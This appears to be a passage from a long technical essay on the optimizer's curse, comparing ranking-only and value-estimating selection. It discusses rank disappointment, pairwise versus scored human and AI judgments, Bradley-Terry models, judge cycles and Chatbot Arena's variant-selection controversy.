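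*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that a forecaster who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, may have poor judgment.

### Weighing reliability without stating a number

All of these failures depend on how the system uses its evidence, not on whether it reports a value. In the town with the booking program, a typical hotel scores 8.0. Suppose one hotel averages 9.6 from three reviews and another averages 9.0 from four hundred. A value-estimating program that uses the raw averages as its estimates will book the first. So will a comparison-only program that picks the hotel with the higher average, even though it never outputs the 9.6.

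If true merits and review errors vary as much as in the earlier example, the posterior means are about 8.3 and 9.0. A traveler who trusts the second option more makes the right choice by booking it, without calculating either figure. A comparison-only system could learn to do the same from past cases where it found out which option was better, if those cases included signals of varying reliability.

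The commenter stipulated that the comparison-only system predicts which choice is better by U. A system that does this well has to take reliability into account, so the claim that its top-ranked option is the best bet is much safer for it than for a system that merely compares impressions. A comparison-only system and one that estimates values would act identically only if they also weighed reliability in the same way. If only one of them takes reliability into account, they may invest the same money in different stocks.

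Some effective altruists, who try to find the ways of giving that do the most good, have argued that the optimizer's curse affects informal choices as well as explicit calculations. A donor might think that a problem is huge and that a certain group needs little money and has a small chance of solving it. The donor compares how good it feels to fund this group with how good it feels to fund others, and picks the group with the strongest feeling. These feelings contain errors, just as written estimates do, so the strongest one is likely to be too strong. Looking at each group from several perspectives can help some of the errors cancel out, but the remaining errors can still affect which group comes first.

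Commenters on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* replied that the favored option may disappoint and still be the best one available, which also applies to the donor. One of them added that errors hardly matter if the best option is ahead of the next by much more than the typical error. The reply is weaker when some impressions are far less reliable than others. People know much more about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor households than about the value of research on AI safety. A donor who compares the two by strength of feeling alone may predictably err in favor of either one.

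### Disappointment in ranks

Worley conjectured that something like the optimizer's curse still occurs when a system has only an ordering of the options. This is true in one simple sense, and the proof is short.

*Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies* (Bowen, 2022) defines an option's true rank as one plus the number of options that are truly better. Suppose someone reads "ranked first" as a prediction that the option's true rank is 1. No rank is better than first, so the prediction is either correct or too optimistic. The disappointment, measured in ranks, is the number of options that are truly better than the chosen one. It is never negative, so its average is above zero if the system sometimes picks an option that is not the best. This holds for any distribution of errors and any prior.

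In the example of a hundred options, an average of about seven are truly better than the winner. With ten options, the average is one or two. Disappointment in ranks therefore grows with the number of options, as disappointment in values does, even though the winner's average true value rises from 1.09 with ten options to 1.77 with a hundred. *Why the tails come apart* describes the general pattern that extreme cases on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome it predicts.

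But the optimizer's curse comes from selection, whereas disappointment in ranks occurs because no option can rank above first. If someone picked one of the hundred options at random and declared it the best, an average of 49.5 others would be better. Selecting by the signals reduces that number to about seven, so selection makes this disappointment smaller. Average disappointment in ranks is also above zero exactly when average regret is, because both require the system to pass over a better option. The proof therefore shows no harm beyond the regret that the commenter had already accepted.

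The disappointment in ranks also doesn't show how much value is lost by choosing the wrong option. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, the disappointment in values is 0.85, but the disappointment in ranks is zero because no option is better than the chosen one. If neighboring options differ in value by 0.2, the chosen option is on average 0.58 to 1.16 places below first, but only 0.12 to 0.23 below the best option in value. If they differ by 1.0, the chosen option is closer to first, at 0.27 to 0.54 places below, but further from the best option in value, also by 0.27 to 0.54.

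Bowen gives a more practical example. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence community, formed a team of "superforecasters" from those whose first-year results were in the top 2 percent. If all the forecasters had been about equally talented, 98 percent of the team would not truly have belonged in the top 2 percent, but the team would still have been almost as good as the best possible one.

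Bowen's remedy is to report a range of ranks, for example that a forecaster is probably between the tenth and the fiftieth best. Someone given this range with the top-ranked option has no reason to expect that option to be truly first. The system can still recommend the same option, and the regret will be the same.

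## Whether comparisons are more accurate than scores

When a comparison-only system and a value-estimating system get the same noisy evidence and weigh it the same way, they choose the same option and so have the same regret. The comparison-only system could still do better if looking at two options together produced better evidence than evaluating each one alone. Looking at options together often does produce better evidence when people are judging, but the findings on AI judges are mixed.

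### Errors that cancel

Suppose an evaluator estimates the merit of two options, and the error in each estimate has variance σ². If the two errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the error in the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The difference between the estimates is 1.41 times as noisy as either estimate when their errors are independent, and equally noisy when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each estimate, so the evaluator knows much more about which option is better than about how good either one is. If the true merits differ by half of σ, the evaluator ranks the options correctly 64 percent of the time with independent errors and 87 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.9.

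In the hotel example, suppose the same dozen generous travelers reviewed both the Harbor and the Orchard. Their generosity raises both averages but cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If a different dozen reviewed each hotel, little of the error from reviewers' generosity would cancel. Engineers who simulate two factory designs often create this correlation deliberately by running both through the same sequence of simulated orders and breakdowns.

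The benefit comes from evaluating the options under the same conditions, so a value-estimating system can get it too. In the example of a hundred options, if 90 percent of the error variance came from an error common to all the options, the average regret would fall from 0.73 to 0.12 for both kinds of system. Asking for a comparison helps when it leads someone to show both options to the same judge, who might otherwise have seen only one.

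### Why order is easier to learn than value

In 1992, the engineer Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues introduced ordinal optimization, a way of choosing among designs when evaluating each one requires a slow, noisy simulation. Their main idea was that you can usually tell which designs are better long before you can tell how good any of them is.

The typical error in an average of n independent runs shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The chance of ranking two designs in the wrong order can shrink much faster. Suppose the true difference between two designs is 0.2 standard deviations of a single run, and the errors are normal and independent.

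| Runs of each design | Typical error in each average | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 8 in a billion |

The last column falls exponentially, roughly in proportion to exp(−n × gap²/4), when the gap, the true difference between the designs, is fixed. Designs that are almost equally good take far more runs to separate, although choosing the worse one also loses less.

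Ho and colleagues also proposed aiming for a good option instead of the best one. Ten options picked at random from a hundred have a 67 percent chance of including at least one of the top ten, so even a rough ranking can quickly produce a shortlist that contains a good option.

More runs help just as much when a system estimates each design's value and picks the one with the higher average. Its average disappointment falls from 0.088 with 25 runs of each design to 0.0005 with 400, because luck soon stops affecting which design wins. After that, the winner's estimate still contains an error, but it is about as likely to be negative as positive.

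Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja found that the exponential rate depends on the tails of the errors. With light tails, the wrong design comes out ahead only if many runs err in its favor, and each additional run makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor. With heavy tails, a single very large error can be enough. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. For one error to reverse the order of the designs after n runs, it has to be about n times the gap between them, and the chance that at least one of the n runs has such an error falls in proportion to 1/n². Doubling the number of runs then cuts the chance to a quarter. With normal errors, doubling the runs would roughly square the chance of a reversal, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million.

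### People who compare and people who score

In the cases so far, the comparisons come from the same measurements as the scores, but people may not compare things this way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A hundred workers did each task and were paid 20 cents each. They were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. In one task, some workers estimated the ages of people in photographs, and others said which of two people was older.

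To compare the two groups, the researchers turned each worker's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, with a tie counting as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no correct answers. For those, the "error" is how often the workers' answers disagreed with each other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave these results:

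| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, comparisons derived from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
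| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them, although the differences for spelling and taglines were small. Some figures are different in the 2014 paper, where direct comparisons did better in every task and the error for distances derived from scores was 46 percent instead of 20.

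These results do not violate the data processing inequality, the theorem that converting data into another form cannot add information. Comparisons derived from a person's scores cannot be more informative than the scores themselves, but the theorem applies to direct comparisons only if they are equivalent to the derived ones. The experiments suggest that they are not, and Shah and colleagues explain this by saying that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. A worker's general leniency cannot account for the gap, because each derived comparison uses two scores from the same worker, so a tendency to guess everyone's age five years too high cancels out.

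Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, used data from six of the tasks to test whether 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores could have come from the same distribution. If they had, a difference this large would occur about three times in a thousand. The test shows that people compare and score differently, but not which method is more accurate.

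A comparison also contains less detail than a score. Suppose two options are nearly equal, and an evaluator can report either how much better one seems or only which one seems better. If the noise is normally distributed and the same in both cases, a majority vote needs about 57 percent more judgments to be as reliable as an average of the reported differences. To be as reliable with the same number of judgments, the vote would need the noise in each comparison to have a standard deviation about 20 percent lower.

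Shah and colleagues tested which effect was larger in practice by pooling the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group, repeating this a hundred times for three of the tasks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the resulting order matched the true one. Tau is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Comparisons did better than scores in all three tasks, with a tau of 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling.

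They also estimated the numerical values from the comparisons, using a model in which people disagree more often about options that are close in value. For distances, the average squared error of these estimates was about half that of the scores (0.17 against 0.33). For piano notes, it was somewhat lower than that of the scores (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, the errors were almost the same (0.36 against 0.35).

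The two papers also prove that, under standard models with normally distributed noise, the errors of both methods fall at the same rate as judgments are added. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is and how widely the true values vary, not on the number of judgments. However, the theory does not give a usable threshold for choosing between them. If the noise in a comparison is as large as the largest true value, the upper and lower bounds in the 2014 paper differ by a factor of more than 500 million. That paper recommends trying both methods on a few questions with known answers.

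### What a ranking leaves out

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that reviewers' scores can be informative beyond their order, even if nothing is known about how each reviewer uses the scale. People often prefer rankings because reviewers use rating scales differently. One reviewer's 7 may be another's 9, so it can seem that only the order of each reviewer's scores is informative.

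Wang and Shah's basic case has two papers and two reviewers. Each reviewer reads one paper, assigned at random. A reviewer always gives a better paper a higher score than a worse one, but an adversary can otherwise choose each reviewer's scale. Neither reviewer has compared the two papers, so anyone who relies on rankings can only guess which is better and will be right half of the time. Wang and Shah found a rule that uses the scores and is right more than half of the time, whatever the scales.

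The proof is closely related to an old puzzle. Someone writes two different numbers on two slips of paper, and a player turns over one slip at random and has to say whether it shows the larger number. The player knows nothing about how the other person chose the numbers. Thomas Cover proposed drawing a random number Z from a distribution that covers the whole number line, such as a normal distribution. If the number on the slip is above Z, the player calls it the larger one, and otherwise the smaller one. There are three cases:

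- If Z is below both numbers, the player always says "larger" and is right half of the time.
- If Z is above both numbers, the player always says "smaller" and is right half of the time.
- If Z is between the numbers, the player is always right.

The chance of success is therefore one half plus half the chance that Z lands between the numbers. If the numbers are 0 and 1 and Z follows a standard normal distribution, the player succeeds 67 percent of the time. If they are 100 and 101, the advantage is still above zero but far too small to notice.

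We can treat the two reviewers' scores as a version of this puzzle. Suppose the better paper is worth 0.8 and the worse one 0.4. Reviewer A reports a paper's true value, and reviewer B adds 1 to it. If A reads the better paper, A's score minus B's is 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6. If A reads the worse paper, it is 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. These are the numbers on the two slips, and we see one of them at random. The larger number means that A has the better paper. This is true for any two scales on which better papers get higher scores.

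Wang and Shah's rule usually chooses the paper with the higher score, and more often when the scores are further apart. In one version, if the scores differ by d, it chooses the higher-scoring paper with probability ½ + ½ × d/(1 + d). In the example, when A reads the better paper, that paper trails by 0.6 and the rule chooses it 31 percent of the time. When B reads the better paper, it leads by 1.4 and the rule chooses it 79 percent of the time. The average is 55 percent. Always choosing the higher score would be right only 50 percent of the time, because the paper B reads always scores higher.

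The rule works because it is more likely to pick the higher-scoring paper when the gap is larger, and any deficit the better paper has under one assignment is smaller than its lead under the other. This holds because each reviewer would score the better paper higher than the worse one. The better paper's two margins, counting a deficit as negative, add up to the sum of those two differences, so their total is always positive. The rule has to be random, since Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing on every pair of scales.

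They extend the result to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two of them. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only which of the two items each reviewer scored higher.

Wang and Shah's rule, which provides this guarantee, is less accurate than choosing the higher score when the scales are comparable. In a simulation with two accurate reviewers, choosing the higher score would never be wrong, but the rule was wrong about 37 percent of the time. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule was wrong about 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for choosing the higher score.

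The result is consistent with the Mechanical Turk experiments because it rests on a different assumption. Wang and Shah assume that a reviewer's scores put the options in the same order as the reviewer's direct ranking would. They say this is realistic for careful work such as peer review, but not for quick online tasks. When the assumption holds, discarding the scores loses information about how much better one option is than another, which is useful when no single judge has seen all the options.

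### AI judges

Language models now do much of this kind of judging, both to evaluate AI systems and to produce rewards for training them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested whether irrelevant features of an answer affect a model's comparisons more than its scores. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. They either scored each answer from 1 to 7 or chose between two answers, with ties allowed. Models often favor an answer because of its position, so the judges compared each pair in both orders and the results were combined.

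One experiment recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The rewriting reversed the judges' preference in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the two answers, but in only about 9 percent when the preference came from scores. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting.

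A judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would rarely reverse its preference, so a low rate of reversals does not by itself show good judgment. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with formatting instructions that a program could check. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, scores were tied 85 to 93 percent of the time and comparisons only 2 to 7 percent. When one answer broke some of the instructions, both methods generally identified the better answer. But if the worse answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as before.

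One possible explanation is that comparing two answers cancels what they have in common and makes their differences stand out, including differences in style. If the judge slightly favors a confident tone, that preference can decide a comparison between two equally good answers, even though it might be too small to change a score. Asking the same judge again would not remove this error. The tests used fairly simple judging prompts and older models, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current judges, particularly those that reason at length before answering.

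Other work favors comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that AI judges agree better with people when they compare answers, because each answer gives the judge a reference point for the other. It also reports that comparisons make both people and models more susceptible to length and tone, which fits Tripathi and colleagues' results. But scores are easier to manipulate with answers deliberately designed to fool the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies of search relevance in which human assessors agreed with each other more when they compared documents.

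AI judges can also be inconsistent when they compare. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested them on software engineering tasks. The two best methods were about 65 percent accurate at comparing translations of code between programming languages. When the order of the answers was reversed, the most accurate methods agreed with their earlier verdicts less than 25 percent of the time on code translation and generation.

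Comparisons also require more judgments than scores, which matters if the number of judgments is limited. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test with 650 questions and 15 pairs of answers for each. Judging every pair in both orders takes 19,500 comparisons. Six answers are enough to form 15 pairs, so scoring each answer once would take 3,900 judgments. The extra comparisons provide repeated evidence about each answer, so a fair test of accuracy would allow as many scoring judgments as comparisons.

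A comparison can retain some information about the margin. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one a judge ranks highest. Its pairwise judge picks one of two answers or declares a tie, and also outputs a confidence level. If that confidence is reliable, it can help distinguish a narrow win from a clear one without scoring either answer.

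## Turning pairwise verdicts into a choice and a rating

A verdict that B is better than A settles a choice between two options. With sixty-four options, someone also has to decide which pairs to compare and how to combine verdicts that may conflict. Different methods can pick different winners from the same verdicts. Some also produce a rating, and the winner's rating can turn out too high, just as an estimate of its value can.

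### When an ordering amounts to a score

Suppose a system's verdicts are complete, meaning that it has one for every pair, and transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If there are finitely many options, some score reproduces the verdicts. One such score is the number of options that each option beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A's score is at least one point higher than B's.

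In the hotel example, the Orchard has a higher guest rating than the Harbor, and both have higher ratings than the guesthouse, so their scores are 2, 1 and 0. A comparison-only program never calculates these scores, but it chooses as if it were maximizing them. This supports the commenter's claim that the two kinds of system act alike, provided the verdicts are complete and transitive.

The score gives only the order of the options. The numbers 900, 3 and 2 would reproduce the same verdicts, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing, and the score would not be wrong if the Orchard turned out to be worth less than 2.

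### Scores from noisy verdicts

Judges often disagree with each other, or with their own earlier verdicts. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the options are. It gives each option i a strength πᵢ above zero and assumes that

chance that i beats j = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A computer fits the model by searching for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 75 of 100. The fitted strengths of A, B and C are then in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, although nobody has compared A with C.

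Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, applies the model to votes from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the formula that converts strengths into the site's scores, which is equivalent to

Arena score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ π.

A 400-point lead therefore means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of the time.

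Only the differences between scores matter, because multiplying every strength by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. A leaderboard of excellent models can therefore show the same scores as a leaderboard of terrible ones. The commenter's comparison-only system had the same property.

The gaps also depend on the judge. If a judge never makes a mistake, the better of two nearly equal options wins every time, and the estimated gap between them is infinite. With a careless judge, the estimated gap between the same two options might be a few points. More generally, a 1957 result by Ford, cited by Singh and colleagues, shows that the model has no finite best fit if the options can be divided into two groups where either nobody has compared options across the groups or one group has won every comparison between them.

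The model also assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 comparisons among four AI models while the mix of tasks gradually changed. Model B had a 90 percent chance of beating model D on the type of task that was common at first, but only a 20 percent chance on the type that became common later. When D left halfway through, the final ranking put A too low and B and C too high, compared with when all four stayed. This matters for the real leaderboard because, by the researchers' count, 205 of its 243 public models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons.

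### When the verdicts form a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself, so a system that gives each option a single score and compares the scores can't produce one. The commenter's advice to take the top-ranked option doesn't help here, because every option loses to another.

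Someone could still pick a winner with a knockout, in which the loser of each match drops out. With three options, two of them meet first and the winner meets the third:

- If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C.
- If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.
- If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B.

The option that sits out the first match always wins, so whoever draws up the schedule chooses the winner.

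A round-robin compares every pair and picks the option that wins the most matches. In this cycle, each option wins one match, so they tie. Borda counting, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, can break the tie if the judge votes several times on each pair. Applied to pairs, it adds up each option's votes against all its rivals, so a large win counts for more than a narrow one. Suppose there are ten votes on each pair:

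| Votes | Knockout | Round-robin | Borda counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle: A beats B 6–4, B beats C 9–1, C beats A 6–4 | Whichever option sits out the first match | Three-way tie | B (A has 10 votes, B 13, C 7) |
| No cycle: A beats B 6–4, B beats C 9–1, A beats C 6–4 | A | A | B (A has 12 votes, B 13, C 5) |

The methods can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C by 6 votes to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 1. Borda counting picks B, with 13 votes to A's 12, because of its large win over C. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge correctly, B is the better choice, since its nine votes against C are evidence of its strength. But choosing B this way makes the result depend on a weak option, because without C, A would win by 6 votes to 4 under every method.

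When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in the same order as Borda counts, so B comes first in both cases. For the cycle, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 60 percent of the time and that A beats C 60 percent of the time. In the judge's actual votes, A beat B and C beat A, each with 60 percent. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the verdicts had formed a cycle.

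A judge may also produce a cycle because it has to name a winner even when neither option is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a traveler thinks that neither a week by the sea nor a week in the mountains is better. If the two were equally good, a ten-dollar discount on the week by the sea would make it the better choice, but for many people the discount would not do that. Other philosophers say that in such cases the options are incomparable or "better" is vague.

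If the options are on a par, forcing the system to pick a better one misrepresents how they are related. Suppose it ranks the week by the sea at full price above the mountains, and the mountains above the week by the sea with the discount. The discounted week is better than the same week at full price, so the verdicts form a cycle. Allowing ties doesn't fully solve the problem. If the mountains were exactly as good as the week by the sea at either price, the discounted week would be no better than the full-price one.

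### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared answers from three AI models to the same instruction, taking every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on about 4 percent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and on about 8 percent when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts did so on 21 to 23 percent, however similar the models were. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

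Some of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judge saw the answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even when the order made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of order but increased the number of violations, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

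The cycles on single instructions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all the instructions. Among 20 AI models, they found no case in which one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. But the averages still did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent.

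Small misfits like this affect rankings that compare every model with a single rival. The benchmark in the study, AlpacaEval, ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all the rankings. They recommend a round-robin with Bradley-Terry scores, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 percent after adjustment for answer length. Because a round-robin needs many comparisons, they also propose a smaller tournament that matches each new model with a few rivals of similar strength.

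Newer judges produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 percent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that such violations are common and more frequent with weaker judges. Most remedies combine the verdicts more carefully, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tries to make the verdicts more consistent before combining them.

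According to *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), research on voting has long shown that cycles are very common when options are nearly equal. These cycles are fairly harmless, because any of the options is almost as good as the best. A cycle among options that differ greatly in merit is more serious, because the schedule of a knockout tournament could determine whether a good or a bad option wins.

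### What a large field selects for

Even without cycles, occasional mistakes add up over a tournament. In a knockout with 64 options, the winner has to win six matches. If the best option wins each match with probability 0.9, it wins the knockout with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. With 1,024 options there are ten rounds, and the chance falls to 35 percent.

This did not happen in the earlier hundred-option example, because each option's noisy reading stayed the same in every match. In the 64-option knockout, the judge can make a new mistake in every match.

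Repeating comparisons works well when mistakes occur independently each time. If each match is the best of three comparisons, the best option wins a match with probability 0.972 and the knockout with probability 0.84. With the best of five, it wins the knockout with probability 0.95. A round-robin takes 2,016 comparisons, versus 63 for a knockout with one comparison per match, but the best option can lose several comparisons and still finish first.

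Repetition makes things worse if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Suppose 64 answers are equally good, but each has a one-in-eight chance of having a confident tone. When a confident answer meets a plain one, the judge picks the confident answer 75 percent of the time. Matches between answers of the same kind are even. If p is the share of confident answers at the start of a round, the expected share among the winners is

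p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.75.

The first term comes from matches between two confident answers, and the second from matches between a confident answer and a plain one. The share of confident answers starts at 12.5 percent and rises to 18, 25, 35, 46, 59 and finally 71 percent, which is the chance that the winner is confident. With 1,024 answers, that chance is 97 percent. With 64 answers and best-of-three matches, it is 90 percent, because repetition strengthens the effect of the judge's preference.

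No merit is lost in this example, because the answers are equally good. But if the confident answers were slightly worse and the judge still preferred them, a larger field would make a worse answer more likely to win. This is one way something like the optimizer's curse could affect a system that only has an ordering, as Worley conjectured. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive rewrite often reversed an AI judge's comparison, which suggests that such preferences are common enough to matter.

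### Disappointment in a win rate

Disappointment in values returns once someone counts the verdicts. Suppose a judge compares each of 100 options with the same baseline 50 times. All the options are exactly as good as the baseline, so each has a true win rate of 50 percent. By chance, the observed win rates vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

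The highest of a hundred normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed win rate averages about 68 percent. Anyone who expects the winner to keep winning at that rate will overestimate it by about 18 percentage points on average. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 68 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 130 rating points, but this option has no real lead.

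The judge only made 5,000 judgments about which of two options was better, so the forecast comes from the person who calculates the win rates. The regret is zero because no better option was available.

With 500 comparisons of each option instead of 50, the disappointment would fall to 5 to 6 points. Another remedy is to test the winner again and ignore the old results, and its new win rate will then average 50 percent. But a new test by the same judge would not correct a recurring mistake, so a confident answer would still beat an equally good plain baseline 75 percent of the time.

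### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found similar selection on Chatbot Arena, where some companies tested several private variants of an AI model and published only the one they preferred. The researchers asked anonymous models who had made them, and between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta then published one model, which took second place, according to the paper's conference version. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

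In a simulation where the variants differed in true strength, choosing the best of 20 raised the published score by about 50 points. The paper also calculates the gain for identical variants, which comes only from noise. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the paper estimates that the best of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high. The approximation it uses is somewhat too large for 50 variants, and if the errors are normal, the average excess is about 14 points.

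Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error for each copy was roughly 20 points in either direction, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. With only two variants, it is hard to tell how much of the 38-point gap reflects a real difference.

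Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied to an earlier claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points. In its own analysis, it found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, objects that the simulation mixes noise in the scores with real differences between variants. It argues that the benchmark has worked as intended if a developer finds a better variant and publishes it.

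In an example from the paper, a company tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest observed score averages about 47 points above the mean of the variants. About 43 of those points are real, so the chosen variant would keep them however many fresh votes it received. Only about 4 would disappear. Arena is therefore right that the large simulated gains are mostly not an optimizer's curse.

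The noise also matters less as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would halve the excess for identical variants, from about 14 points to 7. A score based only on new votes would have no such excess. Arena said that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the published score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

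Choosing among variants can be unfair to other developers even when the gain is real. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants while the other developer submitted only one. Arena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option.

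A real gain in votes may also not carry over to other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, the version with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5 percent of the time, while the version that got 70 percent of its training data from Arena won 49.9 percent of the time. But on MMLU, a general knowledge test, the second version scored 65.9 percent, slightly below the first version's 66.5. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the experiment does not show that the same data would raise a model's score with human voters.

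## Choosing by the wrong merit function

The commenter's fourth claim in the 2019 exchange was that a comparison-only system is as vulnerable to a wrong U as a value-estimating system, and for the same reason. This is true for a single choice among options with known outcomes, because both systems choose the option that ranks highest under U and so suffer the same loss if U is wrong. The size of the loss depends on how U differs from the target, T. The mathematical results range from a reassuring bound to proofs that a nearly perfect U can lead to the worst possible choice.

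### Distortions that change nothing

Suppose a travel site publishes the square of each hotel's guest rating. The Harbor's 8.4 becomes 70.6 and the Orchard's 8.9 becomes 79.2. A program that read these as ratings out of ten would greatly overestimate both hotels but still book the Orchard. Any distortion that keeps the options in order doesn't change what either kind of system chooses. Maier, Maier and David (2025) rely on this fact in *Take Goodhart Seriously* when they treat minimizing an error measure and maximizing a score as the same problem.

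A single choice is more forgiving still, since it depends only on which option comes first. U could shuffle every hotel below the best one without doing any harm. It could also rank ninety-nine hotels perfectly and ruin the holiday by placing the hundredth above them. (Even a distortion that preserves the order can do harm when outcomes are uncertain, because the sizes of possible gains and losses then matter.)

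### How much a wrong merit function can cost

Suppose U is never more than e away from T, for any option. Then the option that comes first under U is at most 2e worse than the best option by T:

1. The chosen option scores at least as high under U as the best option does.
2. The chosen option's value by T is at most e below its score.
3. The best option's score is at most e below its value by T.

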